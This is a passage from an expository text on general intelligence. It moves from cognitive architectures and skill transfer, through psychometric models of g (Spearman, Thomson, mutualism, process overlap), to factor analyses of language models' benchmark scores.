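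To find out whether people use means-ends analysis, researchers have to compare the intermediate steps. Anderson quotes a person thinking aloud during a four-disc puzzle. The person wanted to move disc 4, noticed that disc 3 was in the way, decided to move disc 3, and then noticed that disc 1 was in the way of that. Anderson and Nicholas Kushmerick also found that the time people take to make a move correlates strongly with the number of subgoals they have to set before it. In the three-disc solution above, this predicts a long pause before the first move and a shorter one before the fifth. Simply recalling the seven moves in order would not explain those pauses.

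This is good evidence that people sometimes use means-ends analysis, at least on puzzles. Anderson believes the method is innate in humans and other primates, but matching a program to adults' behaviour can't show this, because adults could have learned it.

A model's close match to human behavior can also mislead if the researcher has too much freedom in building the model. Anderson notes that some researchers write a separate model for each person, which makes it hard to say what is true of people in general. He also describes an attempt to explain children's subtraction mistakes by faulty procedures. In 1982, Richard Burton accounted for a large fraction of the mistakes this way, but he needed more than a hundred different faults. Later studies suggested that students usually subtract correctly and that their mistakes are often unsystematic.

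### Weak methods and the need for knowledge

Weak methods are problem-solving methods that need little knowledge of the domain, such as means-ends analysis, hill climbing, and trying every possible sequence of moves. They apply to many problems, but on large ones they often leave too many possibilities to check.

The three-disc Tower of Hanoi has only $3^3 = 27$ possible arrangements, so a computer can try them all. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering $35^6$, or about 1.8 billion, sequences. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need half an hour to look six moves ahead and more than 100,000 years to look twelve moves ahead. A general technique called alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that can't affect the choice, but at best it doubles the depth that a program can reach in the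 same time.

Means-ends analysis doesn't help much in chess. A player can easily see the difference between an opening position and checkmate, but not which of 35 moves would reduce it. Besides the size of the problem, part of the difficulty is that chess has no simple ranking like that of the discs by size in the Tower of Hanoi. That ranking makes search unnecessary, so means-ends analysis goes straight to the solution even with twenty discs, which have about 3.5 billion arrangements.

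Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, argued in 1977 that a program's power comes mainly from its knowledge and much less from its method of reasoning. He and Douglas Lenat later called this the knowledge principle. Feigenbaum worked on expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge, often as if-then rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to recommend treatment for serious infections. Under one of its roughly 500 rules, an organism was probably *Bacteroides* if it was rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and able to grow without oxygen.

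In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues gave ten cases of meningitis to MYCIN and to doctors at Stanford, and asked eight outside specialists to judge the prescriptions without knowing who had written them. The specialists found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of their judgements, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five infectious-disease experts on the Stanford faculty. MYCIN beat the best of these experts by only two judgements out of eighty, so the test shows that it was about as good as they were at prescribing for one kind of infection.

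MYCIN could do nothing outside its field, and its knowledge was limited even within it. In 1984 the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that, for a patient with cholera, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient might die of the disease long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN had no rule for this because its builders could rely on doctors to know that a dying patient can't wait that long. People use a huge amount of such knowledge in any job, and a programmer who has to write it down rule by rule will leave most of it out.

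The Stanford group removed MYCIN's medical rules and kept the reasoning program for use elsewhere. This program starts from a question, finds rules that could answer it and then tries to establish their conditions. Other developers added rules about lung function to create PUFF, a program that interprets breathing tests. The reasoning program carried over to the new domain immediately, as the procedure view would predict. But it was useless until someone wrote a new set of rules, which is what Feigenbaum's principle would lead us to expect.

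### Soar and ACT-R

Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, programs that model the fixed mechanisms of the mind and use them to perform many different tasks. They are designed to learn rules, whereas people had to write the rules for expert systems.

Soar, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, chooses an operator at each step. If its rules don't determine which one to choose, Soar sets a subgoal of making the choice and may use weak methods to search for an answer. When it finds an answer, it stores the result as a new rule so that it doesn't have to search again in similar situations. According to Anderson, Newell thought that routine work and difficult problem-solving have the same underlying organisation and differ mainly in how much search they involve.

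Anderson's own architecture, ACT-R, keeps facts and skills in separate memories. Skills are production rules, each pairing a condition with an action. For example, when the goal is to prove that two triangles are congruent, a rule can set the subgoal of proving that their corresponding parts are congruent. In ACT*, an earlier version, a beginner works slowly from remembered facts and examples, using means-ends analysis. Practice turns this work into production rules, which become faster and more reliable with use.

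Both architectures combine the two views of general intelligence. They use the same machinery for choosing actions, setting subgoals and learning in every domain, but most of their rules are specific to a particular task. Anderson estimates that a modest one-semester course in the programming language LISP requires about 500 rules. Students' progress looked orderly when his team counted errors by rule, but not when it counted them by broad type of activity, such as writing variables. Students who learned one rule quickly were no more likely than other students to learn similar rules quickly. Extra practice could bring students of different abilities to the same level on the rules, after which they did equally well on other tests of the material.

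Anderson concluded that acquiring a skill basically means learning each of its rules. But the data come from courses in particular subjects, so they don't show whether learning LISP would help someone with an unrelated skill such as cooking.

### How much one text editor helps with another

If skills consist of rules, practicing one task should help with another that uses some of the same rules. This prediction is a modern version of Edward Thorndike's idea that training transfers between two tasks only to the extent that they have identical elements. Singley and Anderson (1985) tested it in *The transfer of text-editing skill* by teaching computer novices to use text editors.

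The experiment lasted six days, with three hours of editing a day. The learners were students from a secretarial school who could already type well. Some used Emacs, which shows a page of text at a time, for all six days. Others spent the first four days on a line editor, either ED or EDT, or two days on each, and then switched to Emacs. A line editor shows only one line at a time and requires typed commands to change it. To predict how much skill would transfer, the researchers wrote production rules for each editor and counted the rules the editors shared, giving more weight to frequently used rules. According to the National Academies' *Transfer*, they needed 107 rules to simulate all three editors.

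They measured transfer as a percentage of the improvement that practice on the new editor itself would have brought:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{T_{\text{first day}} - T_{\text{switched}}}{T_{\text{first day}} - T_{\text{same editor}}} \times 100\%.$$

Here $T$ is the time per edit. People who started with ED needed 115 seconds per edit on the first day and 44 seconds on the third. People who spent two days on EDT and then switched to ED needed 46 seconds on the third day. The transfer was therefore (115 − 46)/(115 − 44) = 69/71, or about 97%, which means that two days with EDT helped almost as much as two days with ED.

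The table uses figures from Niels Taatgen's *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (2013). It shows the transfer for planning time, which leaves out most of the typing, and the predictions of Taatgen's model.

| What people were planning | Switch | Measured transfer | Predicted from shared rules | Predicted by Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to the right line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
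| Moving to the right line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Moving to the right line | ED or EDT to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Editing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Editing the line | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Editing the line | ED or EDT to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

(A figure above 100% means that people who switched were slightly faster than people who had used the same editor all along.)

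Counting shared rules correctly predicts more transfer between the two line editors than from either of them to Emacs. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) also reports that a production-rule model successfully predicted training times for two screen editors that differed only in the structure of their commands. But Singley and Anderson's count predicts only about half of the transfer to Emacs, so people must have carried over something that the rules didn't capture.

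### Taatgen's smaller building blocks

Taatgen thinks production rules are too large to be the units of transfer. To delete a line, for example, a person presses control-k in Emacs but types "d" in EDT. Because the keystrokes differ, the rules for the two editors may count as different rules, even though the rest of the procedure is the same. Taatgen breaks rules down into tiny operations that either compare two pieces of information or copy one from one place in the mind to another. His model has 1,188 operations that compare and 504 that copy. None of them refers to a particular subject, because the model stores specifics such as "control-k" separately.

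As the model practises a task, it joins operations that often occur together into larger units. Some of these units contain nothing specific to the task, so another task can use them. Taatgen's example is counting from 2 to 5. The model outputs the first number, retrieves the next one from memory, checks whether it has reached 5, and repeats if not. To work out whether a canary is an animal, the model can retrieve "a canary is a bird" and then "a bird is an animal", stopping when it reaches the category in the question. The steps are nearly the same, so a model that has learned to count learns to answer such questions faster.

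Taatgen also applied the theory to far transfer, using an experiment by Julia Karbach and Jutta Kray (2009). They trained people for four days to alternate between judging whether a picture showed cars or planes and judging whether it showed one item or two. The task changed on every second trial, with no reminder, so people had to keep track themselves. A control group practised the tasks separately. The people who had practised switching improved more than the control group at switching between two new tasks. They also did better at remembering a series of totals and at the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour.

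Taatgen argues that switching trains people to prepare for the next trial before it appears. In the model, this requires operations that check both what is on the screen and what the model is currently doing. Combining these checks also helps the model rehearse the totals in the memory task and focus on the ink colour in the Stroop task. After training on switching, the model prepared more often in all three tests, and its scores improved as people's had. The model also wrongly predicted that the control group would get worse at the memory task.

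This shows that small shared operations could produce far transfer, but several of Taatgen's choices helped produce it. He wrote both a preparing strategy and a simpler waiting strategy into the model for each test, and made it use the preparing one while it practised switching. The model also rearranges the steps of a new task to overlap as much as possible with those of earlier tasks. Taatgen defends this by arguing that people probably reuse what they know too, but the amount of transfer therefore depends partly on an assumption about reuse. He acknowledges that several other studies of mental training found no far transfer.

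In his model's simulations of the text editors, transfer declined with longer practice on the first editor, because later practice mostly produced rules specific to that editor. If people learn in the same way, they may rely on general procedures as beginners and on specialised ones as experts. An experiment that tests only experts could then miss general procedures that were important when those experts were learning.

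Making skills fully interchangeable is hard, even in a program designed for reuse. In *Obstacles to the skill-based approach*, Hoekstra, Taatgen and Martens tried to build models of new tasks entirely from skills written for old ones. They identified three obstacles, which they say also affect many other architectures: working memory is too inflexible, goal selection is too rigid, and a rule cannot run unless all its conditions hold.

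## Correlations among people's test scores

ACT-R and the General Problem Solver are models of how one person might solve a problem. Intelligence tests measure how people differ, and psychologists have mostly studied problem solving and individual differences separately. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, use chess to illustrate the distinction. If players differ mainly in how much they have trained, the amount of training helps predict who will win but doesn't explain how anyone chooses a move. Even so, the best-known evidence for general intelligence comes from differences between people.

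### The positive manifold and *g*

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and it is one of the most reliable findings in their field. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported it in 1904 after comparing children's performance in several school subjects with their ability to tell musical pitches apart.

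A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 if they show no linear trend. The table shows some of Spearman's correlations. The numbers in brackets come from a model with a single general factor.

| | Classics | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 (0.77) | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 (0.72) | 0.64 (0.60) | |
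| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 (0.64) | 0.54 (0.54) | 0.45 (0.50) |

Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of hidden variables that would reproduce a table like this one. Spearman used one variable, *g*, and supposed that each score was a mixture of *g* and something specific to the test. A test's loading is its correlation with *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

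$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j.$$

The loadings are 0.96 for classics, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics and 0.67 for pitch discrimination. The model therefore predicts a correlation of 0.96 × 0.67 = 0.64 between classics and pitch discrimination, close to the 0.66 that Spearman found.

One factor is usually not enough for larger sets of tests. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, go together more closely than *g* alone would predict. Modern models therefore have several broad abilities, such as fluid and crystallized intelligence, with *g* above them. Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, fitted such a model to the scores of 1,112 people, with fifteen subtests, five broad abilities and *g*. According to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically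 accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores on intelligence tests. (Researchers have also looked for a general factor in the scores of AI systems, for instance in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023).)

### A summary or a cause

A table of correlations that are all positive, known as a positive manifold, always yields a general factor. We therefore can't infer from the existence of *g* as a statistic why the scores correlate.

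Van der Maas and colleagues compare *g*, understood as a cause of test scores, to temperature. If you hang several thermometers in each of several rooms, their readings will correlate because each room's temperature affects all the thermometers in it. But *g* could instead be like an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing without causing their performance.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006), describes imaginary biologists who measure water quality, plants and animals in many lakes. If lakes that are good in one respect tend to be good in all the others, factor analysis will produce a general factor for lakes. Clean water, plants and fish can all help each other, so the biologists wouldn't have to conclude that the better lakes have more of some hidden substance.

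Spearman thought *g* might be a kind of mental energy. Later candidates include mental processing speed, working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) and brain size. Many of these are related to test scores, but researchers haven't agreed on any of them as the single cause of *g*.

Even if *g* has a single cause, that cause might not be a procedure. Suppose some people's nerve cells work faster. This could help them with both chess and cooking even if the two skills have no procedure in common, just as a faster chip speeds up unrelated programs. The competence view is therefore compatible with *g* having a single cause.

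### Thomson's sampling model

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

Suppose there are $N$ elements, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in any other. Test A draws on a share $p$ of the elements and test B on a share $q$. A person's score is the sum of their strengths in the elements that the test uses. If every element has a variance of 1 across people, the scores have variances of $pN$ and $qN$. The two tests share $pqN$ elements on average, and only these make the scores vary together, so their covariance is $pqN$. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

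$$r = \frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN \times qN}} = \sqrt{pq}.$$

With 1,000 elements and shares of 0.4 and 0.6, test A uses 400 elements, test B uses 600, and they have about 240 in common. The correlation is 240/√(400 × 600) = 0.49.

Since √(pq) = √p × √q, the correlations are the same as if each test had a loading on *g* equal to the square root of its share. Thomson's model therefore predicts the same pattern as Spearman's, and no table of correlations can show which is right. Thomson's model also explains why complicated tests tend to have high loadings, since they probably use more elements.

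However, the shares it needs can be very large. To reproduce Spearman's loadings, classics would have to use 92% of all the elements and pitch discrimination 45%. It is hard to think of a set of mental elements that would make both figures plausible.

Thomson also didn't specify what the elements were, which Conway and colleagues consider a major weakness. If the elements are procedures, his model is a version of the procedure view with a great many procedures, none of them required by every test. If they are pieces of knowledge, it fits the competence view better.

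In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues set out three objections to sampling theory that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck had raised. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although on this theory they should draw on few elements. Some tests that seem unrelated, such as searching a display and searching one's memory, correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. And brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas damage to widely shared elements should cause general ones.

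The digits example is mainly a problem for the assumption that tests sample elements at random. Repeating digits backwards requires people to rearrange them as well as remember them, so it could use rather different elements from repeating them forwards, even though the tests look similar. Specific impairments are also less puzzling if some elements serve only one kind of task. The narrow tests with high loadings are harder to explain, because unless someone specifies the elements, it is always possible to claim that a seemingly simple test uses many of them. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues added that they weren't sure the findings behind these objections were robust.

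### The mutualism model

Van der Maas and colleagues' own explanation, the mutualism model, assumes that different abilities help each other grow, so test scores can correlate even if the tests share no elements. For example, a child with better short-term memory can develop better strategies, which then let the child use short-term memory more efficiently.

The model borrows its equation from biologists who study how species affect each other's numbers:

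$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j \ne i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}.$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's level of ability $i$, $a_i$ controls how fast it grows, and $K_i$ is the limit it would reach on its own. $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows near the limit, and the second adds the help from other abilities. In the model, the limits differ from person to person, but $M$ is the same for everyone.

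Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by $a_i x_i/K_i$ then gives $x_i = K_i + \sum M_{ij}x_j$, so an ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the others. For two abilities that help each other equally, $x_1 = K_1 + Mx_2$ and $x_2 = K_2 + Mx_1$. The solution is

$$x_1 = \frac{K_1 + MK_2}{1-M^2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{K_2 + MK_1}{1-M^2},$$

as long as $M$ is less than 1.

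When $M = 0.3$, the abilities of someone with limits of 10 and 6 settle at about 13.0 and 9.9. For someone with limits of 10 and 10, both abilities settle at about 14.3. The second person's first ability is higher, even though both people have the same limit for it.

Now suppose the two limits are unrelated across people and vary equally. Each ability then has a variance proportional to $1 + M^2$, and their covariance is proportional to $2M$, so the correlation between them is

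$$r = \frac{2M}{1+M^2}.$$

When $M$ is 0.3, the correlation between the adults' scores is 0.6/1.09 = 0.55, which is about as strong as the correlations between many real tests. The model produces this correlation even though nobody in it has a general ability and the limits are independent of each other.

Much weaker effects can produce the same correlation if there are more abilities. With only two, $M = 0.05$ gives a correlation of 0.10. With sixteen that all help each other equally, it gives 0.51, because each ability also helps the others indirectly. This is useful to the model's supporters because improving one ability often does little for distant ones, as van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that when all the influences are equal, the model predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

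Gilles Gignac has criticised the mutualism model, which assumes that abilities start out unrelated. This implies that the correlations should be low in young children, but he says that *g* is stable from age three. He also thinks it very unlikely that mutual help would happen to produce a pattern that one factor can explain. In several sets of data, he didn't find the leftover correlations he expected. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that his main premise is wrong.

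A one-factor pattern needn't be a coincidence, because equal influences would produce one, although there is no obvious reason why real influences would be equal. How much of a problem the age of three is for the model depends on how fast abilities grow before then. The model allows many growth rates, so it is hard to refute on this point.

### Process overlap theory

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is a sampling model that specifies the kinds of process involved. Some processes serve one domain, such as mentally rotating a shape. Others serve many domains, especially executive-attention processes such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and switching between tasks. No process is necessary for every question on every test, so the theory includes no single general ability. It is close to a modest version of the procedure view.

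The theory also differs from Thomson's in how processes combine. In a simplified version of the formula that Conway and colleagues use, a person's chance of answering a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G-b_G)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S-b_S)}}.$$

$G$ is the person's strength in the general processes that the question requires, $S$ is their strength in the specific ones, and $b_G$ and $b_S$ are the difficulties of the two parts. The formula multiplies the chances of success on each part, so a person has to succeed at both. If both difficulties are 0, someone with $G = 0$ and $S = 0$ has a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5). Someone with $G = -2$ and $S = 2$ has the same total strength but only about a 10% chance (0.12 × 0.88). Better spatial skills cannot raise this person's chance above 12%.

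Descriptions of process-overlap theory differ on whether one general process can make up for another. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, say that it can't, so someone who is easily distracted can't compensate by being good at switching tasks. In Conway and colleagues' formula, however, strengths within the same domain add up, and their simulation treats executive attention as one domain. One general process can therefore make up for another, but general and specific processes can't make up for each other.

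In that simulation, each of 1,000 imaginary people had 200 independent processes, with 50 each for executive attention, reasoning, verbal tasks and spatial tasks. A verbal question typically used six executive processes and fourteen verbal ones, while a reasoning question used fourteen executive processes and six reasoning ones. Conway and colleagues simulated nine tests of 100 questions each, and a standard model with *g* at the top fitted the scores almost perfectly.

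Each executive process has a 12% chance of being used in a verbal question, so the chance that a 100-question verbal test never uses it is $0.88^{100}$, or about three in a million. In practice, every test draws on all fifty executive processes, and a person's total strength in them acts much like a general ability. Unlike a causal *g*, this total consists of unrelated parts. If the theory is right, measures of several of these parts should each explain something about *g* that the others don't. In the simulation, measures of inhibition (suppressing unwanted responses), updating working memory and switching tasks each explained about 16% of the variation in *g*.

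Two studies from 2021 looked for this pattern in real people. In *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues reanalysed data from 228 adults aged 18 to 30 who had taken 18 short tests of reasoning, memory and clerical speed, along with three reaction-time tasks. In one task, which measured selective attention, participants indicated the direction of an arrow among distracting arrows. In another, which measured sustained attention, they responded only to an italic X in a long series of letters. The third measured the speed of simple decisions. Each task had easier and harder versions, so the researchers could separate the effect of extra difficulty from basic speed.

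All three measures were related to *g*, but none explained any of its variation beyond what the others did. What they had in common accounted for about a quarter of that variation. Controlling for attention also barely changed the correlations between reasoning, memory and clerical speed. These results look more like the effect of one shared influence than of several separate ones. Troche and colleagues suggest that the number of processes a task needs may matter more than which processes they are. But they think it would be premature to reject process overlap theory, partly because they measured only two kinds of attention and used reaction times throughout.

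Frischkorn and von Bastian reanalysed data from 237 adults aged 18 to 36, who took four tests of fluid intelligence and four tasks each for inhibition, shifting between tasks and removing old information from working memory. To isolate the executive part of a task, they compared conditions that needed more control with conditions that needed less. Overall response times on the inhibition and shifting tasks correlated at −0.36 with fluid intelligence, which means that faster people tended to score higher. The executive parts correlated more weakly with fluid intelligence, at −0.22 for removing information, −0.16 for coping with two tasks in the same block, and about zero for switching between them.

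The executive factors that Frischkorn and von Bastian could measure reliably were unrelated to one another, as process overlap theory predicts. They failed to measure inhibition reliably, so its absence from the results is not evidence against the theory. The intelligence tests also had time limits, which may have exaggerated the importance of speed. Frischkorn and von Bastian think their results count against the theory but admit that its supporters could reply that general speed itself consists of several processes. They add that supporters could say this about almost any unfavourable result until researchers agree on how to measure a single process.

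Conway and colleagues had a similar problem with real data when they reanalysed three studies of 243, 234 and 945 people, some of whom probably took part in more than one. Only one of the three measures of executive function explained a separate part of *g*, whereas all three did in the simulation. They blame this largely on methodological problems in the earlier studies. They may be right, but so far the separate contributions that the theory requires are much clearer in the simulation than in real data.

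### Evidence that could separate the models

If mutualism is right, children who are ahead in one ability should later make faster progress in others. Researchers can check this by testing the same children several times. In 2026, Ren and colleagues reported this pattern after testing 160 primary-school children in China three times. They concluded that fluid intelligence and associative learning, the ability to connect pieces of information, strengthen each other.

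Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) disputed this in August in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*. They couldn't get the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five statistical models. In the kind of model Ren and colleagues used, children with better associative learning made larger gains in fluid intelligence, but the effect of fluid intelligence on gains in associative learning wasn't statistically significant.

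Sorjonen and colleagues then ran the analysis backwards in time, which should reverse the sign of a genuine effect. It stayed positive, which would imply, paradoxically, that being ahead in one ability leads to a decline in the other. A fourth model found no effect in either direction, and a fifth fitted the data well without including any direct effects. Since all five fitted well, the data can't show whether the abilities helped each other. (Sorjonen and others had earlier made a similar criticism of a 2017 study by Rogier Kievit and colleagues, which found mutual effects between vocabulary and reasoning in adolescents and young adults.)

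This weakens the support for mutualism but does not refute it. In the model that found an effect, the estimate was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.50. A study this imprecise could easily miss weak effects, which are enough to produce substantial correlations when there are many abilities.

Average test scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The gains have tended to be larger for fluid than for crystallized intelligence, according to *To g or Not to g?*, a study of children aged 7 to 15. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the positive manifold weakened.

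These two trends can happen together because adding ten points to everyone's scores leaves every correlation unchanged. The correlations weaken if people come to differ less in whatever their scores have in common, or if they become more specialised. Specialisation could fit any of the models. In the mutualism model, for example, time spent on one ability may come at the expense of another, which makes some values of $M$ negative. The Austrian result is evidence against the idea that *g* has a fixed importance, but it doesn't count against any particular explanation of *g*.

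Although genes are present before abilities develop, a gene's association with several abilities doesn't establish a common cause, because the mutualism model also predicts such associations. Suppose $M$ is 0.3 and a genetic difference raises only the limit $K_2$, by one unit. When growth ends, the second ability has risen by 1/(1 − 0.09) = 1.10 units and the first by 0.3/(1 − 0.09) = 0.33. A study of adults would link the gene to both abilities even though it acts directly on only one. Under mutualism, the effect should begin with one ability in young children and spread to the other later. If the gene works through a causal *g*, both abilities should show the effect from the start. Following the same genetic differences through childhood could therefore help to separate the two explanations.

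Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population due to genetic differences. The heritability of *g* increases with age, which van der Maas and colleagues explain by supposing that genes help set the limits $K$. Richard Nisbett and colleagues objected that the sampling and mutualism models don't distinguish genetic effects from environmental ones. The reply is that $K$ depends on both, although van der Maas and colleagues concede that the original model doesn't include an outside environment that responds to a child's abilities.

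To fill this gap, they borrow an idea from the economist William Dickens. A child with a slight talent for basketball gets more practice and better coaching and becomes a better player, which leads to even better coaching. The same could happen with school subjects. This might explain why crystallized tests such as vocabulary and arithmetic are highly heritable and also load highly on *g*, which is odd if *g* is a biological quantity separate from learning. Kan found that a combined model could reproduce this pattern in simulations. But that model also includes sampling and gives some abilities, such as working memory, a more central role, and a model with so many parts can fit a wide range of results.

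### From many people to one mind

All these explanations concern why some people score higher than others. Processes that everyone performs equally well therefore disappear from the correlations, however important they are. Suppose a person's score in each of two domains is their strength in a shared procedure plus an independent skill specific to the domain. The correlation between the two scores is

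$$r = \frac{\text{variance of the shared procedure}}{\text{variance of the shared procedure} + \text{variance of the specific skill}}.$$

If the specific skills have a variance of 1 and the shared procedure has a variance of 0.25, the correlation is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If everyone is equally good at the procedure, its variance is zero and so is the correlation, even though every person uses it in both domains. Breaking a goal into subgoals could be such a procedure. If all healthy adults can do it about equally well, it will explain very little of the difference between their intelligence test scores.

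The procedure view predicts that scores will still correlate among people with equal knowledge and practice, but they will do so only if those people differ in how well they carry out the shared procedures. A positive correlation also doesn't show that two skills have any parts in common, which is a problem for the competence view. Two entirely separate skills will correlate if children who go to better schools learn both of them better.

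A correlation across people can be the reverse of what happens within one person. Skilled typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, but any typist who hurries will make more mistakes. Someone who only compared typists with one another might conclude that typing faster improves accuracy.

The positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among test scores, rules out a mind made of wholly separate skills that develop for unrelated reasons, because the scores would then be uncorrelated. The correlations could come from a shared process, a common biological influence, schooling, or one skill improving another. To find out which, researchers have to change one ability in a person and measure the effect on the others.

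## Correlations among language models' benchmark scores

Developers and researchers test and compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. If researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test, they can apply the methods of the previous section directly. They also know details about models that they rarely know about people, such as a model's exact size, which helps them work out why the scores correlate.

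Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, credits Ryan Burnell and colleagues with the first such analysis, in 2023. They studied 29 models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They needed three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, to describe the scores. The fit was poor, as they expected with so few models. Studies of larger samples have found one dominant factor.

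### A stronger general factor than in people

For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac downloaded 3,862 models' scores on twelve tests from the website Hugging Face in March 2024. Many of the models were near-copies of one another, and removing these left 591. The tests were meant to cover reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, more than *g* typically does in people.

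Part of this gap is due to noise. People get tired and distracted, and their tests are short. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliabilities of two tests (how consistent their scores are, from 0 to 1), then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_A R_B}.$$

Ilić and Gignac report a median reliability of 0.97 for the models' tests and suggest 0.75 to 0.80 for the parts of a standard human intelligence test. Correcting for measurement noise raises the models' average correlation only slightly, to 0.73/0.97 = 0.75, but raises people's from about 0.475 to 0.475/0.78 = 0.61. This removes a little under half of the gap between the two averages. Some of the rest probably arises because the models' tests were all in text and included no spatial problems.

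The highest correlations were between tests of knowledge. Scores on law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with scores on medicine and health. Developers train most models on overlapping collections of text that cover both subjects, so a model that has learned more about one has usually learned more about the other. The competence view can explain this correlation without assuming a shared procedure.

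Ilić and Gignac expected four separate abilities below the general factor, including fluid reasoning, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. This is weak evidence against a separate fluid ability in language models, because their tests of it were poor. Two consisted of mathematical word problems, and in the third, models had to identify the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

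They called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac and a colleague had earlier argued for achievement, on the grounds that an intelligence test needs unfamiliar problems and that benchmarks are unlikely to provide them, given how developers build and train models. The psychologist Douglas Detterman raised a similar doubt in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and proposed giving such a machine a new set of intelligence tests that its makers couldn't prepare it for. Even if the models' scores reflect achievement, the procedure view could still be right, since procedures can be learned too.

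### Three tests from neuropsychology

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models and ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. They concluded that many benchmarks measure much the same thing, and gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three tests that psychologists use to examine more basic abilities:

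- **Raven's matrices:** the solver works out which pattern completes a three-by-three grid.
- **Spatial working memory:** the solver opens boxes to find hidden tokens, without reopening boxes that can't contain one.
- **Wisconsin card sorting:** the solver sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, which changes without warning.

Each test came in text and picture versions. In text, the best models matched or beat people on all three. On a Raven's test made of letters instead of shapes, for example, GPT-5 got 54% of the multiple-choice questions right, and people got 43%. Most models did worse with pictures, whereas people did much better on the picture version of Raven's, averaging 81% in an earlier study. The new human samples had only nine to eleven people. All ten models date from 2025, so the gap on pictures may have narrowed since.

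The memory test gave models a full record of their earlier moves, so they didn't have to remember anything. People given this record scored 0.98 out of 1, but several models scored close to zero on the hard picture version. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to work with information they already have, whereas people have trouble remembering it. However, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the pictures came with text that added no information. GPT-5 could evidently keep track of the boxes, so it probably had trouble reading the pictures.

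Across the ten models, the average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on standard benchmarks. But scores on the picture version of Raven's correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With at most ten models, the true correlation for Raven's could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Still, a factor that dominates one set of benchmarks may not extend to a different kind of test.

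### Removing the trend over time

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which is enough to make their scores correlate, just as shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children because both increase with age. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but more than half the scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

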